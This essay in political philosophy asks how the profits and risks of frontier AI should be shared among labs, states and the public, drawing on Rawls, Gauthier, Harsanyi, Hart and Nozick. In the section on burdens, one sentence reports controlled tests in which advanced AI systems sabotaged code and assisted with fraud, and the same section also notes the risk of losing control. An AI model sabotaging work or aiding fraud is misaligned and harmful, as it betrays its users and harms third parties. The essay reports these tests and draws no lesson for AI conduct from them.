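# Distributive justice in sharing the benefits and risks of frontier AI

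## What frontier AI brings, who is affected and what a fair division must settle

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system leaves the frontier once better ones overtake it. A general-purpose system can draft contracts, write computer code, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, unlike a program that only reads X-rays or plays chess. Only a handful of companies, called AI labs or developers, develop frontier AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds its own models, as does xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The best-known Chinese lab is DeepSeek.

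Frontier AI brings large gains and, according to the labs that build it, grave dangers. How to divide both among the labs, states and the public is a question of distributive justice, the part of moral and political philosophy concerned with who should have what. "The public" here means everyone in any country who is affected by frontier AI but neither owns nor runs a lab.

Cost keeps the number of labs small, because a lab has to pay for processors, data, specialised staff and electricity before it knows what a new model will earn. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds that a company that already owns a cloud business can spread those costs over many services and reserve scarce chips for itself. He cites a Stanford count in which industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, up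 from 60 per cent a year earlier. Cheaper and openly released models lower some of these barriers, though their makers still depend on the same advanced chips and large data centres.

### The money, and how far to trust the figures

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the first leading model developer to do so. Its figures below come from the prospectus it filed with the US regulator, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Quarterly results of this kind are not normally audited. The company's value at the end of its first week of trading comes from Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

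OpenAI is still private and publishes no such accounts. Its revenue figure comes from one unnamed person in a Bloomberg story, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The loss figure comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which gives no source for it. The valuation is better supported because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed it on television, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026).

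| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing, unaudited) | about $10 billion (one unnamed source, unaudited) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million (company filing, unaudited) | $10.9 billion, leaving out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares (origin not given, unaudited) |
| Value of the company, November 2026 | $1.6 trillion (share price) | $1.25 trillion (price in a private funding round) |

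The two revenue figures are not exactly comparable because the companies have counted revenue differently. Anthropic's value also depends on which shares are counted. At the price of the share sale, it was worth $1.5 trillion with staff options and other promised shares included, and about $1.1 trillion without them. Anyone who proposes to give the public a percentage of a lab has to specify what that percentage applies to.

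Investment is larger still. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend a total of up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculated this total from the companies' own estimates in earnings releases and calls. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing.

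The two specialised labs therefore have little profit to share for now. They do have share value, which is the price investors put on profits they expect later. A tenth of the two companies' operating profits for the third quarter of 2026 would have brought the public nothing, since neither had any, while a tenth of their shares would have been worth about $285 billion on paper at the valuations above. Such values move quickly. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* put Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, roughly $150 billion more than it was worth at the end of the same week.

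### Who receives the benefits

Early investors and employees are the first to gain from share value. Two venture capital firms, Menlo and Lightspeed, each held a stake worth $25 billion after Anthropic's first week of trading, and the listing made thousands of employees millionaires. Foreign investors also hold stakes, including a group from the United Arab Emirates that joined OpenAI's latest funding round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The public can now buy Anthropic shares, but that helps only people with savings to spare.

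Many more people use frontier AI systems than own them. Friar said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI told investors that about 100 million of them pay. More than nine in ten therefore benefit without paying a fee, although OpenAI also earns money from advertising. Counting only a lab's profits would miss most of this benefit.

It is harder to say who gains from cheaper goods and faster work. Marciniak reviews an experiment with 453 professionals in which access to ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the assessed quality by 18 per cent. Marciniak also reviews a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with the largest improvement among the least experienced. These results don't show who keeps the gain. The employer may raise wages, expand, or cut staff and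 keep the savings. Customers gain if competition pushes prices down. In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that an industry with very few sellers could keep prices high, so that shareholders gain instead of customers.

Who benefits from scientific results, such as better climate models, depends on whether a lab or its customers publish them. Anyone with the training and equipment can use a published result, but if the lab or customer keeps it secret or patents it, it becomes another source of profit.

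### Who bears the burdens

Job losses from AI fall on particular people. In a study that Marciniak cites, Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to text and image generators lost jobs and earnings after ChatGPT and similar tools came out, and that strong records did not protect them. It is uncertain how far this will spread. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) repeats the International Monetary Fund's estimate that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Exposure means only that AI could affect the work, for better or worse.

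Misuse is deliberate harm done with an AI system, such as fraud or a cyberattack, while an accident is harm that nobody intended. Either can hurt people who have never dealt with the lab. Anthropic lists misuse and security threats among the risks in its prospectus, and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) mentions controlled tests in which advanced systems sabotaged code and assisted with fraud. Such tests show what the systems can do but are weak evidence of how often it will happen.

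Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, would be far worse. Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks" to society. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Everyone bears that risk, whether or not they own shares in an AI company or have ever used a chatbot.

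Concentrated power is a burden even if no accident follows. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic's seven co-founders keep just over half of the shareholder votes. The outside investors together therefore cannot outvote them, and members of the public have no shareholder vote unless they buy shares. Marciniak argues that control over computing also gives a few companies influence over which firms enter the market, which research goes ahead and on what terms governments and universities get access.

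Investors, staff and subscribers each agreed to terms with a lab, but most of the people who bear the burdens of frontier AI did not. Much of the dispute about fairness starts from their lack of agreement.

### Terms for the dispute

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. In parts of West London, data centres took up so much of the local electricity grid's capacity that, from 2022, some housing developers were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Marciniak, who takes the case from a London Assembly report, notes that data centres were not the only cause. But the grid company allocated capacity first come, first served, and the price a data centre paid for its place in the queue did not include the cost of delaying the people behind it.

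The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a new system has a 99 per cent chance of earning a lab $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of doing $2,000 billion of damage. For everyone taken together the expected value is

0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $2,000 billion = −$10.1 billion.

But suppose the lab goes bankrupt once it has lost $100 billion. Its own sum is then $9.9 billion − $1 billion = $8.9 billion, so it has a reason to go ahead. The difference between the two sums is an externality. Expected value also adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are, which limits its use in judging fairness.

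The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* deals mainly with principles for the benefits and burdens of economic activity "among individuals in a society". That wording fits citizens better than it fits a company worth over a trillion dollars, and almost every decision about frontier AI raises the question of how far a handful of labs can be treated as individuals. The encyclopedia's general entry on justice contrasts distributive justice with corrective justice, which concerns who must repair a wrong. If a lab carelessly lets its system leak a hospital's records, corrective justice concerns what the lab owes the patients. Distributive justice concerns whether those patients should have had a share in the lab's gains, or faced the risk at all, which would be in question even if nothing had leaked.

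### How the debate arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom closed his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with what he called the common good principle. In O'Keefe's wording, it holds that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. It doesn't specify what each person should get. O'Keefe and his colleagues tried to give the principle legal form with the Windfall Clause, an advance promise by AI firms to share any extreme profits. For some years, mostly specialists discussed these ideas. Then valuations rose, and in June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund. According to people who spoke to Cappelletti and Kim (*Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity, though not 50 per cent. President Trump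 also took up the idea. Zuckerman (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026) suspected that such a fund might serve mainly to shield the companies from regulation and competition. In October Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to its shareholders' approval, and Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America.

Sanders's case combines two claims. He says that AI stores up knowledge and creative work from many generations and that the companies in effect stole that work, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. The charge of theft belongs to corrective justice and would justify repaying the writers, artists and others whose work the labs took. The appeal to inherited knowledge is distributive and would cover many more people. *The Case for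 Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) develops a version of this appeal in which AI rests on ideas, data and methods that people around the world built up over millennia. If the claim rests on that inheritance, it is hard to see why only Americans should be paid.

The size of each person's share depends heavily on who is included. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI together would be worth about $1.4 trillion at the November valuations. That would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people a one-time payment of roughly $170, or each of roughly 340 million Americans about $4,200. Neither payment would by itself make anyone safer from an accident.

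Anyone who designs a division of benefits and risks, or has to judge one, must therefore take a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a standard of fairness, which may be what self-interested parties would accept because each does better than without a deal, what people would accept with bargaining power set aside, or a fair return for what each has put in.
2. Decide who counts as a party, and whether a lab counts in the way a person does.
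3. Fix the baseline, meaning what each party may call its own if no agreement comes about, and a rule for dividing what the parties gain by agreeing.
4. Decide how much a contribution should earn, and what people who contribute nothing may still claim.
5. Decide whether a lab may expose people to a danger they have not accepted, and on what conditions.
6. Settle who pays when harm occurs, including harm too large for the company that caused it.
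7. Work out how states should share benefits and risks, given that most of them have no frontier lab.
8. Pick the instrument that will carry the public's share, such as a tax, a fund, a block of shares or a binding promise.
9. Find a way to hold the labs to the agreement when breaking it would pay.

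## Choosing a standard: mutual advantage, impartial agreement or fair return

Anthropic's promise of 5 per cent of its shares can seem generous or stingy, depending on the standard of fairness. Under mutual advantage, the baseline for judging the 5 per cent is what the company and the public would each have without a deal. Under impartial agreement, the right share is one that people would accept without knowing whether they would be a founder of Anthropic or a freelancer who has lost work to a chatbot. Under fair return, or reciprocity, the right share depends on what the public has put in.

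Mutual-advantage and impartial-agreement theories are both contractarian, meaning they derive principles of justice from an agreement. They differ over what the parties know and want when they agree, and that difference greatly affects what a lab owes.

### Mutual advantage

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes imagined people without a government who mainly want to survive and live in some comfort. He assumed that they are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help. Nobody can trust anyone else, so each has a reason to attack first, and few people bother to farm or build because someone may take the result. They would all do better under shared rules. Hobbes concluded that a rational person will give up the freedom to do whatever he likes if others do the same, and that people need a ruler strong enough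 to punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

This argument does not require people to care about each other, but it depends heavily on rough equality, because people who have nothing to fear from their neighbours have much less reason to make peace with them. Hobbes also accepted agreements made under pressure, holding that a man who promises a ransom to save his life is bound to pay it unless the law releases him.

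The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people would accept moral limits even without the ruler Hobbes thought necessary. *Morals by agreement* starts from the fact that when everyone directly pursues their own interest, they often all end up worse off than if they had acted differently. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave while completing the book, Gauthier (1983) agrees that selfishness is rational in a perfectly competitive market, where each buyer and seller takes prices as fixed. Problems begin, he argues, when each person's best choice depends on what others choose in response.

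Frontier AI is in this position because a handful of labs watch each other closely. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to spend six months testing a new system or release it immediately. The invented scores below show how well each would do, counting both profit and the danger to the lab itself.

| | Lab B tests first | Lab B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests first** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
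| **Lab A releases at once** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each lab gains a point by releasing at once, whatever the other does, so both release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Gauthier argued that a rational person will act on a shared principle in such cases, as long as she expects the others to do so too. In late essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he proposed replacing the usual theory of rational choice, in which each person maximises, with one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Requiring Pareto-optimality rules out both labs releasing at once, but it doesn't settle how to share the gains from a deal, since a split of 99 to 1 can be just as Pareto-optimal as an equal one.

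Bargaining power affects the outcome because Gauthier's parties know who they are and what they have. Suppose a lab and a country could together earn $10 billion a year from a data centre. If the lab could earn $6 billion elsewhere, it will refuse any deal that leaves it with less, so the country can get at most $4 billion. If the country has the only suitable power supply and the lab could earn just $1 billion without it, the country could get as much as $9 billion. This maximum differs even if the country is equally poor in both cases. Gauthier does not let a party count what it gained by making others worse off before the talks, which excludes some advantages of force, but a party with better alternatives still gets more.

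Under the mutual advantage standard, frontier AI labs have good reason to agree on limits with one another and with any state that can offer them something, such as electricity, chips, customers or legal protection. The public's share depends on what the public can offer or withhold. American voters can elect a government that regulates Anthropic, but the people of a small island state with few internet users and no data centres have almost nothing to bargain with.

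Those islanders are the main problem for the theory. If a lab would earn more by exposing them to a danger than it could gain from any deal with them, mutual advantage gives it no reason to stop. Their capacity to suffer matters only if someone with bargaining power happens to care about them. The agreement in the theory is also hypothetical. Labs and the public never negotiated as equally rational and informed parties, and a purely selfish company can reasonably ask why it should keep a promise that it would have made but didn't.

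A defender can reply that the theory attempts something harder than its rivals do, which is to give reasons to people who don't care about others at all, and that those who do care remain free to give more. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a critique of Gauthier that also tries to repair his theory, concedes that some of the theory's unwelcome results can't be avoided. According to the paper, whether to accept them depends on whether practical reason is only about finding means to ends that people already have. The defender's reply explains why the islanders get so little, but it doesn't make that look fair. Mutual advantage is more convincing as a guide to which deals labs will sign than as a test of whether those deals are just.

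### Impartial agreement

John Rawls, an American philosopher, tried to remove the influence of bargaining power. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society in what he called the original position. They choose from behind a veil of ignorance, so they don't know their class, race, sex, talents, religion or plans in life, though they do know general facts about economics and psychology. They also want as much as they can get of what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan. Since they don't know whether they will be a founder or a freelancer, they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves.

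Rawls argued that they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* gives in his later wording:

1. Everyone has an equal right to a full set of basic liberties that is compatible with the same liberties for all.
2. Inequalities have to be attached to positions that are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they have to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

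The last part, the difference principle, allows a founder to hold billions if the rules that make this possible leave the worst-off people better off than any other rules would. Liberties take priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle, so a lab that had gained control over elections could not make up for it by handing out shares.

Rawls's parties reach the difference principle by maximin, a cautious method of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thought this method reasonable only under special conditions, which *Breaking the Legend* (2010) summarises: the parties can't tell how probable each outcome is, they care little about getting more than the cautious option guarantees, and the other options might have unacceptable outcomes.

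Gauthier objected to calling this an agreement because people who don't know what distinguishes them from one another have no basis for bargaining, so one representative person could make the choice alone. Rawls accepted the description. He wanted to stop people from using lucky circumstances to get better terms, and a choice without bargaining prevents this.

T. M. Scanlon kept the idea of impartial agreement but dropped the veil of ignorance. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every set of principles allowing it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. People know their own circumstances but look for principles that others with the same aim could also accept. To apply the test, one compares the strongest complaint any single person has against a principle with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternatives. Small complaints from many people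 don't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

If a principle let labs train their systems on patients' medical records without asking, a patient could complain that strangers may learn of her illness. If labs had to ask, an engineer could complain about the delay, which is a much weaker objection. But another patient may be waiting for a treatment that the research would speed up, and his complaint could be as serious as hers. The test leaves that comparison to judgement, and critics often say it relies too heavily on the word "reasonably". It does clearly rule out treating the patient's complaint as weaker because she can't afford a lawyer. Scanlon's followers disagree about how to count a complaint about a small chance of great harm, a question that matters a good deal for AI.

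### Does Rawls's theory apply to AI?

Rawls intended his principles for the basic structure of society (its constitution, property law, economy and other major institutions), not for every private decision. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI now falls under these principles because people and technology together make up the basic structure. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare offices to check eligibility, and banks to decide on loans. Gabriel works at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, so he was arguing for stricter demands on his own industry.

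He finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of justice to a practice, and thinks such AI systems meet both. The first is that the practice profoundly affects people's chances in life. The second is that it has a role in what Rawls called background justice. Many separate transactions, each acceptable, can add up to such inequality that poor people have to take whatever terms the rich offer. Society needs institutions that correct this drift, and algorithms now do part of that work when they allocate credit or welfare.

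Gabriel then works out what the principles would require of AI in these roles:

- **Publicity.** Developers and users of a system have to test it beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language. They also need a public justification, so a company's private goals are not enough.
- **Basic liberties.** The system must treat people consistently under the rules. Gabriel suggests adding a right to privacy to Rawls's list, because AI makes surveillance and manipulation easier.
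- **Fair opportunity.** It is not enough to ignore race or sex when sorting job applicants. People of similar ability should end up with roughly similar prospects, which may mean correcting for disadvantages that arose earlier.
- **The difference principle.** A system fails if it leaves the worst-off worse off than before, however efficient it is. It should also make them as well off as any alternative design would.

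The demand about alternative designs counts against letting labs build what they like and taxing the profits later. Gabriel argues that such redistribution is not enough, because some inequalities, especially in social standing and self-respect, are easier to prevent in the design than to repair with money. On his view, 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares could not by itself make up for a model that humiliates welfare claimants.

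It is less certain how far this argument reaches. Gabriel's clearest examples are systems that make or shape official decisions, but people use frontier models for many other things too, including writing birthday poems. He grants that the case for background justice is inconclusive outside the major institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that philosophers also disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. Some include only institutions that can legally force people to comply, while others include institutions that deeply affect people's lives. If the narrower view is right, the difference principle applies to the laws that tax and regulate a lab, and the lab's own duty is to support just institutions and not undermine them. Gabriel's argument is therefore stronger when applied to what labs' systems do inside courts, banks and welfare offices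 than to how a lab divides its profits.

It also leaves open whether the worst-off are those in one society or in the whole world. Rawls applied the difference principle within one society. Gabriel had already pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that a strong worldwide version would require AI to benefit the poorest people in the world.

### Harsanyi's objection

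The economist John Harsanyi accepted Rawls's veil of ignorance but thought Rawls had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He argued that someone who doesn't know who she will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest expected wellbeing, which is also the one with the highest average wellbeing.

Take a society of ten people and three possible rules for sharing the gains from AI. The invented figures measure wellbeing.

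| Rule | Nine people each get | The tenth gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | (9 × 100 + 10) ÷ 10 = 91 |
| B | 60 | 30 | (9 × 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57 |
| C | 95 | 25 | (9 × 95 + 25) ÷ 10 = 88 |

Harsanyi's parties choose A and Rawls's choose B. Compared with C, B gives nine people 35 fewer points each so that the tenth person can have 5 more. Harsanyi found this kind of result hard to believe. He compared maximin to refusing an excellent job in Chicago and taking a bad one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash. His own rule of maximising average wellbeing still often means moving money towards the poor, because an extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

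Rawls could answer that the parties have no grounds for assuming equal chances, and that they choose once, for life. They must also be able to keep their agreement, and the tenth person under A might find it unbearable to live by rules that sacrifice her for others' comfort. This reply works best when the worst outcome is terrible and nobody knows how likely it is, which fits the loss of control over advanced AI rather well. It is weaker for dividing profits among people who already have enough to live on, because accepting some inequality for a much larger total does little harm.

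### What people choose behind a veil

Researchers have tried to test Rawls's and Harsanyi's competing predictions about what people would choose. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer gave 34 groups of five students a choice of four principles for distributing income. The students could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while capping inequality. In practice rounds, each student picked a principle and was randomly assigned to one of five income classes, with money at stake. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments found support for mixed principles with a guaranteed minimum. In the table above, a minimum of 20 would favour rule C.

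Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the method to AI. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension check. Each person joined a group of four in a game about harvesting trees, with a small cash bonus for every tree. Some fields had many trees and others few. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping with the harvest. It could help the players in the worst positions, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning which field they had, while a control group knew their field when they chose.

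The table shows how the veil affected the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. Odds are the number of people who choose something divided by the number who don't. If half the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent did so behind the veil.

| Study | What changed | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
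| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Game played live on screen | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B", with charts | 196 | no significant effect |

The large figure in the first study is very imprecise, and the two biggest studies point to a more moderate effect. The veil made no clear difference in the fifth study, which left out a sentence about helping disadvantaged players, so that sentence may have prompted people to think about fairness in studies that included it.

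Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would keep to their choice once the veil was gone. They gave each person a new field and asked which principle they would want in another round. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that principle even though it would now disadvantage them, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29 per cent of those who chose behind the veil and 33 per cent of the control group kept to that principle when it no longer benefited them.

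Finally, the researchers looked at why people chose as they did. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, on a standard statistical measure. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent and political views for less than 3 per cent. These results count against the idea that people protect the worst-off merely to insure themselves. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have given a respectable reason for a choice they had made on other grounds.

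The experiments give Rawls only limited support against Harsanyi. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so someone who wanted a guaranteed minimum had to pick one extreme or the other. All of them lived in the United Kingdom, the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and the extra round used to test their loyalty was hypothetical. Nobody in the game had built or paid for the AI assistant. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing cases in which one party owns it, as a lab usually does. They also say that such findings can't settle what is just. The results are most useful as a warning about procedure, because a lab that designs its own scheme for sharing profits already knows its position, just as participants in the control group knew which field they had.

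### Fair return

Rawls also described society as a fair system of cooperation, in which everyone who does their part benefits on terms that all can accept. He placed this idea of reciprocity between pure concern for the general good and mutual advantage. People who cooperate expect to gain, but Rawls measured the gain from a fair starting point, whereas mutual-advantage theorists measure it from what each person already has. Writers therefore cite him in support of both impartial agreement and fair return.

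The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the idea of reciprocity more precisely in 1955. If some people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. For example, if neighbours keep a well clean by not washing clothes in it, anyone else who uses the well shouldn't wash clothes there either. Rawls called this the duty of fair play. In his later version, it applies only if the scheme is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits.

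Under the fair return standard, frontier AI labs owe something back for what they have taken from others. They rely on publicly funded research, on courts that enforce contracts, and on text, pictures and code that people made available. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* bases its claim for sharing on inputs of this kind. The labs' debt may be large, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to threaten them.

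Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, argued against the duty of fair play in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns entertaining the street, each for one day a year. Nozick thought you wouldn't have to give up your day when your turn came, even if you had enjoyed listening, because people can't place you under an obligation by giving you benefits you never asked for.

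Rawls's condition that people accept the benefits voluntarily answers much of this objection. A neighbour who merely hears the loudspeaker hasn't accepted a benefit, but a lab that collects billions of pages to train a model has sought one out. The condition also means that a member of the public who never wanted an AI summary at the top of her search results owes the company nothing for it.

Hart's version, however, fits some contributors better than others. A woman who posted recipes in 2009 was not following the rules of a joint enterprise with future AI labs. Programmers who share code under a licence that requires credit fit better, because they follow a rule and expect others to follow it. Taxpayers who funded the research also fit fairly well, although labs and their staff pay tax too.

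Brian Barry, a British political theorist, argued in essays around 1980 that reciprocity can't settle who should control resources in the first place. Reciprocity requires people to repay benefits and keep agreements, but both presuppose that people already have something that is theirs to give. A fair return for training data therefore depends on whether the writers had a right to refuse its use. If they did, the labs owe them payment or damages. If published text is free for anyone to learn from, the writers' claim is closer to one for gratitude.

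In 1990, Allen Buchanan distinguished two kinds of reciprocity theory. In self-interested theories, such as Gauthier's, people get what their usefulness to others allows them to bargain for. In the other kind, contributors owe each other fair terms even when the stronger side could force a better deal. Buchanan criticised both for making people's claims depend on their ability to contribute, which excludes those who can't. This is a serious gap when applying the theories to frontier AI, because its dangers also fall on infants and people too ill to work.

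### Nozick's entitlement theory

Nozick's own theory competes with all three standards, because he rejected the idea that anyone should distribute wealth. He held that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. If either step involved injustice, somebody has to rectify it. He considered a distribution that meets these conditions just, whether or not it is equal, useful or good for the worst-off.

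Nozick's best-known argument concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from any distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Everyone paid willingly, so Nozick concludes that the new distribution is just too. To keep the original one, the state would have to keep interfering with people's free choices. On his view, OpenAI may keep what people pay for ChatGPT, just as Chamberlain may keep what his fans pay, and freelancers who lose work to a cheaper chatbot have no complaint as long as nobody stole from them or deceived them.

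That doesn't clear the labs, since their entitlement depends on how they got their wealth. If a lab took copyrighted books without permission, its wealth came partly from an unjust acquisition and it owes rectification. Nozick also held that nobody may take unowned things for themselves if that leaves others worse off than when everyone could use them. And subscribers who pay for a dangerous system can't consent to its risks on behalf of their neighbours.

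The main reply to Nozick is the argument from background justice that Gabriel takes from Rawls. A long series of voluntary deals can leave some people with no real choice but to accept the next one. Nozick's argument is also harder to apply to labs, because Chamberlain's talent was his own, while a lab is a company, and the law created companies, limited their owners' losses and decided how long copyright lasts. Someone who says that a lab is entitled to its profits under the existing rules still has to explain why those rules are fair, which requires either one of the other standards or an argument that such property rights exist without the law.

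### What each standard requires, and how arguments switch

| Standard | What a lab has to do | What decides whether 5 per cent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual advantage | Accept limits and payments that leave all the parties better off than without a deal | What each side would have without the deal, and what each adds to it |
| Impartial agreement | Follow and support rules that people would accept without knowing their position, or could not reasonably reject | Whether different rules would do more for the worst-off, or would leave nobody with so strong a complaint |
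| Fair return | Repay those whose contributions it has accepted | What others put in, less what they have already received |
| Entitlement | Respect property and contracts, and repair past wrongs | Whether it has repaid everyone it wronged; anything more is a gift |

People who argue about AI often switch standards without noticing. A politician might say, "The labs built this from what all of us wrote, so the public should own half of it. The money should go first to workers who lose their jobs. And the companies should agree, because otherwise Congress will do something worse."

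The opening claim appeals to fair return, which supports paying people in proportion to what they wrote, and a warehouse worker who loses his job to a robot may have written very little. Putting him first makes sense as a principle that people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but then his claim doesn't depend on anyone's writing. The warning about Congress appeals to mutual advantage. It gives the companies a reason to sign, but a big enough threat would give them the same reason to sign an unfair deal.

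A good way to find the switch is to change a fact that matters to only one standard. Suppose the labs had paid every writer the full price for every page. If the politician would still demand half, contribution was never her main reason. Suppose instead that Congress had lost all power over the labs. If she would now settle for 1 per cent and call it fair, she had based her demand for half on what the public had the power to get. Likewise, an executive who calls 5 per cent a fair return on public research should be willing to pay more if someone shows that the research was worth more.

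A speaker can use several standards if he ranks them. A fund could first pay writers what the labs owe them and then spend the rest on the people who are worst off. The warehouse worker would get his money from the second part, so his share wouldn't depend on having helped to write the training data.

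## Deciding who counts as a party, and whether AI labs resemble individuals in a society

We can't apply any of these standards until we have decided who the parties are. Suppose five labs agree to test every new system for six months and to give away 5 per cent of their profits. The agreement has every party's consent if only the labs count as parties, but not if the parties are all the people who may gain or lose from frontier AI, since roughly eight billion people have not consented.

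Rawls once allowed companies to be parties. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he used "person" for nations, business firms, churches and teams as well as human beings, although he gave human individuals "a certain logical priority". Everyone who took part in a practice or was affected by it had a right to equal liberty, so firms could not settle matters just among themselves. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he listed "associations (states, churches, or other corporate bodies)" as one possible kind of party, but chose continuing persons instead, such as heads of families who care about their descendants. They agree on principles for the basic structure of society, and Rawls warned that these principles might not suit private associations or dealings between nations. Anyone who puts five labs behind the veil of ignorance changes both the parties and the subject of the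 agreement, and can't assume that Rawls's conclusions still follow.

The comparison may still be useful. We can test it by checking whether labs operate under the conditions that make people need principles of justice.

### The circumstances of justice

The philosopher David Hume described these conditions in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If nature supplied everything anyone could want, he argued, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. People wouldn't need property either if they all cared about others as much as about themselves. In extreme scarcity, such as after a shipwreck, he thought survivors could seize whatever might save them, whoever owned it. Rules of justice are useful when there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but too little to satisfy everyone, and when people favour themselves and their friends.

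Hume also made justice depend on power. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or make them regret any mistreatment. He thought humaneness would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them.

Rawls took over most of Hume's account and called the conditions the circumstances of justice. They include:

- **Rough equality.** The parties' powers are similar enough that none of them can dominate the rest.
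- **Mutual vulnerability.** Each is open to attack, and the others can block its plans if they act together.
- **Moderate scarcity.** Cooperation produces real gains, but less than the parties between them demand.
- **Differing aims.** The parties have different plans and make conflicting claims. They also know too little, and tend to judge in their own favour.

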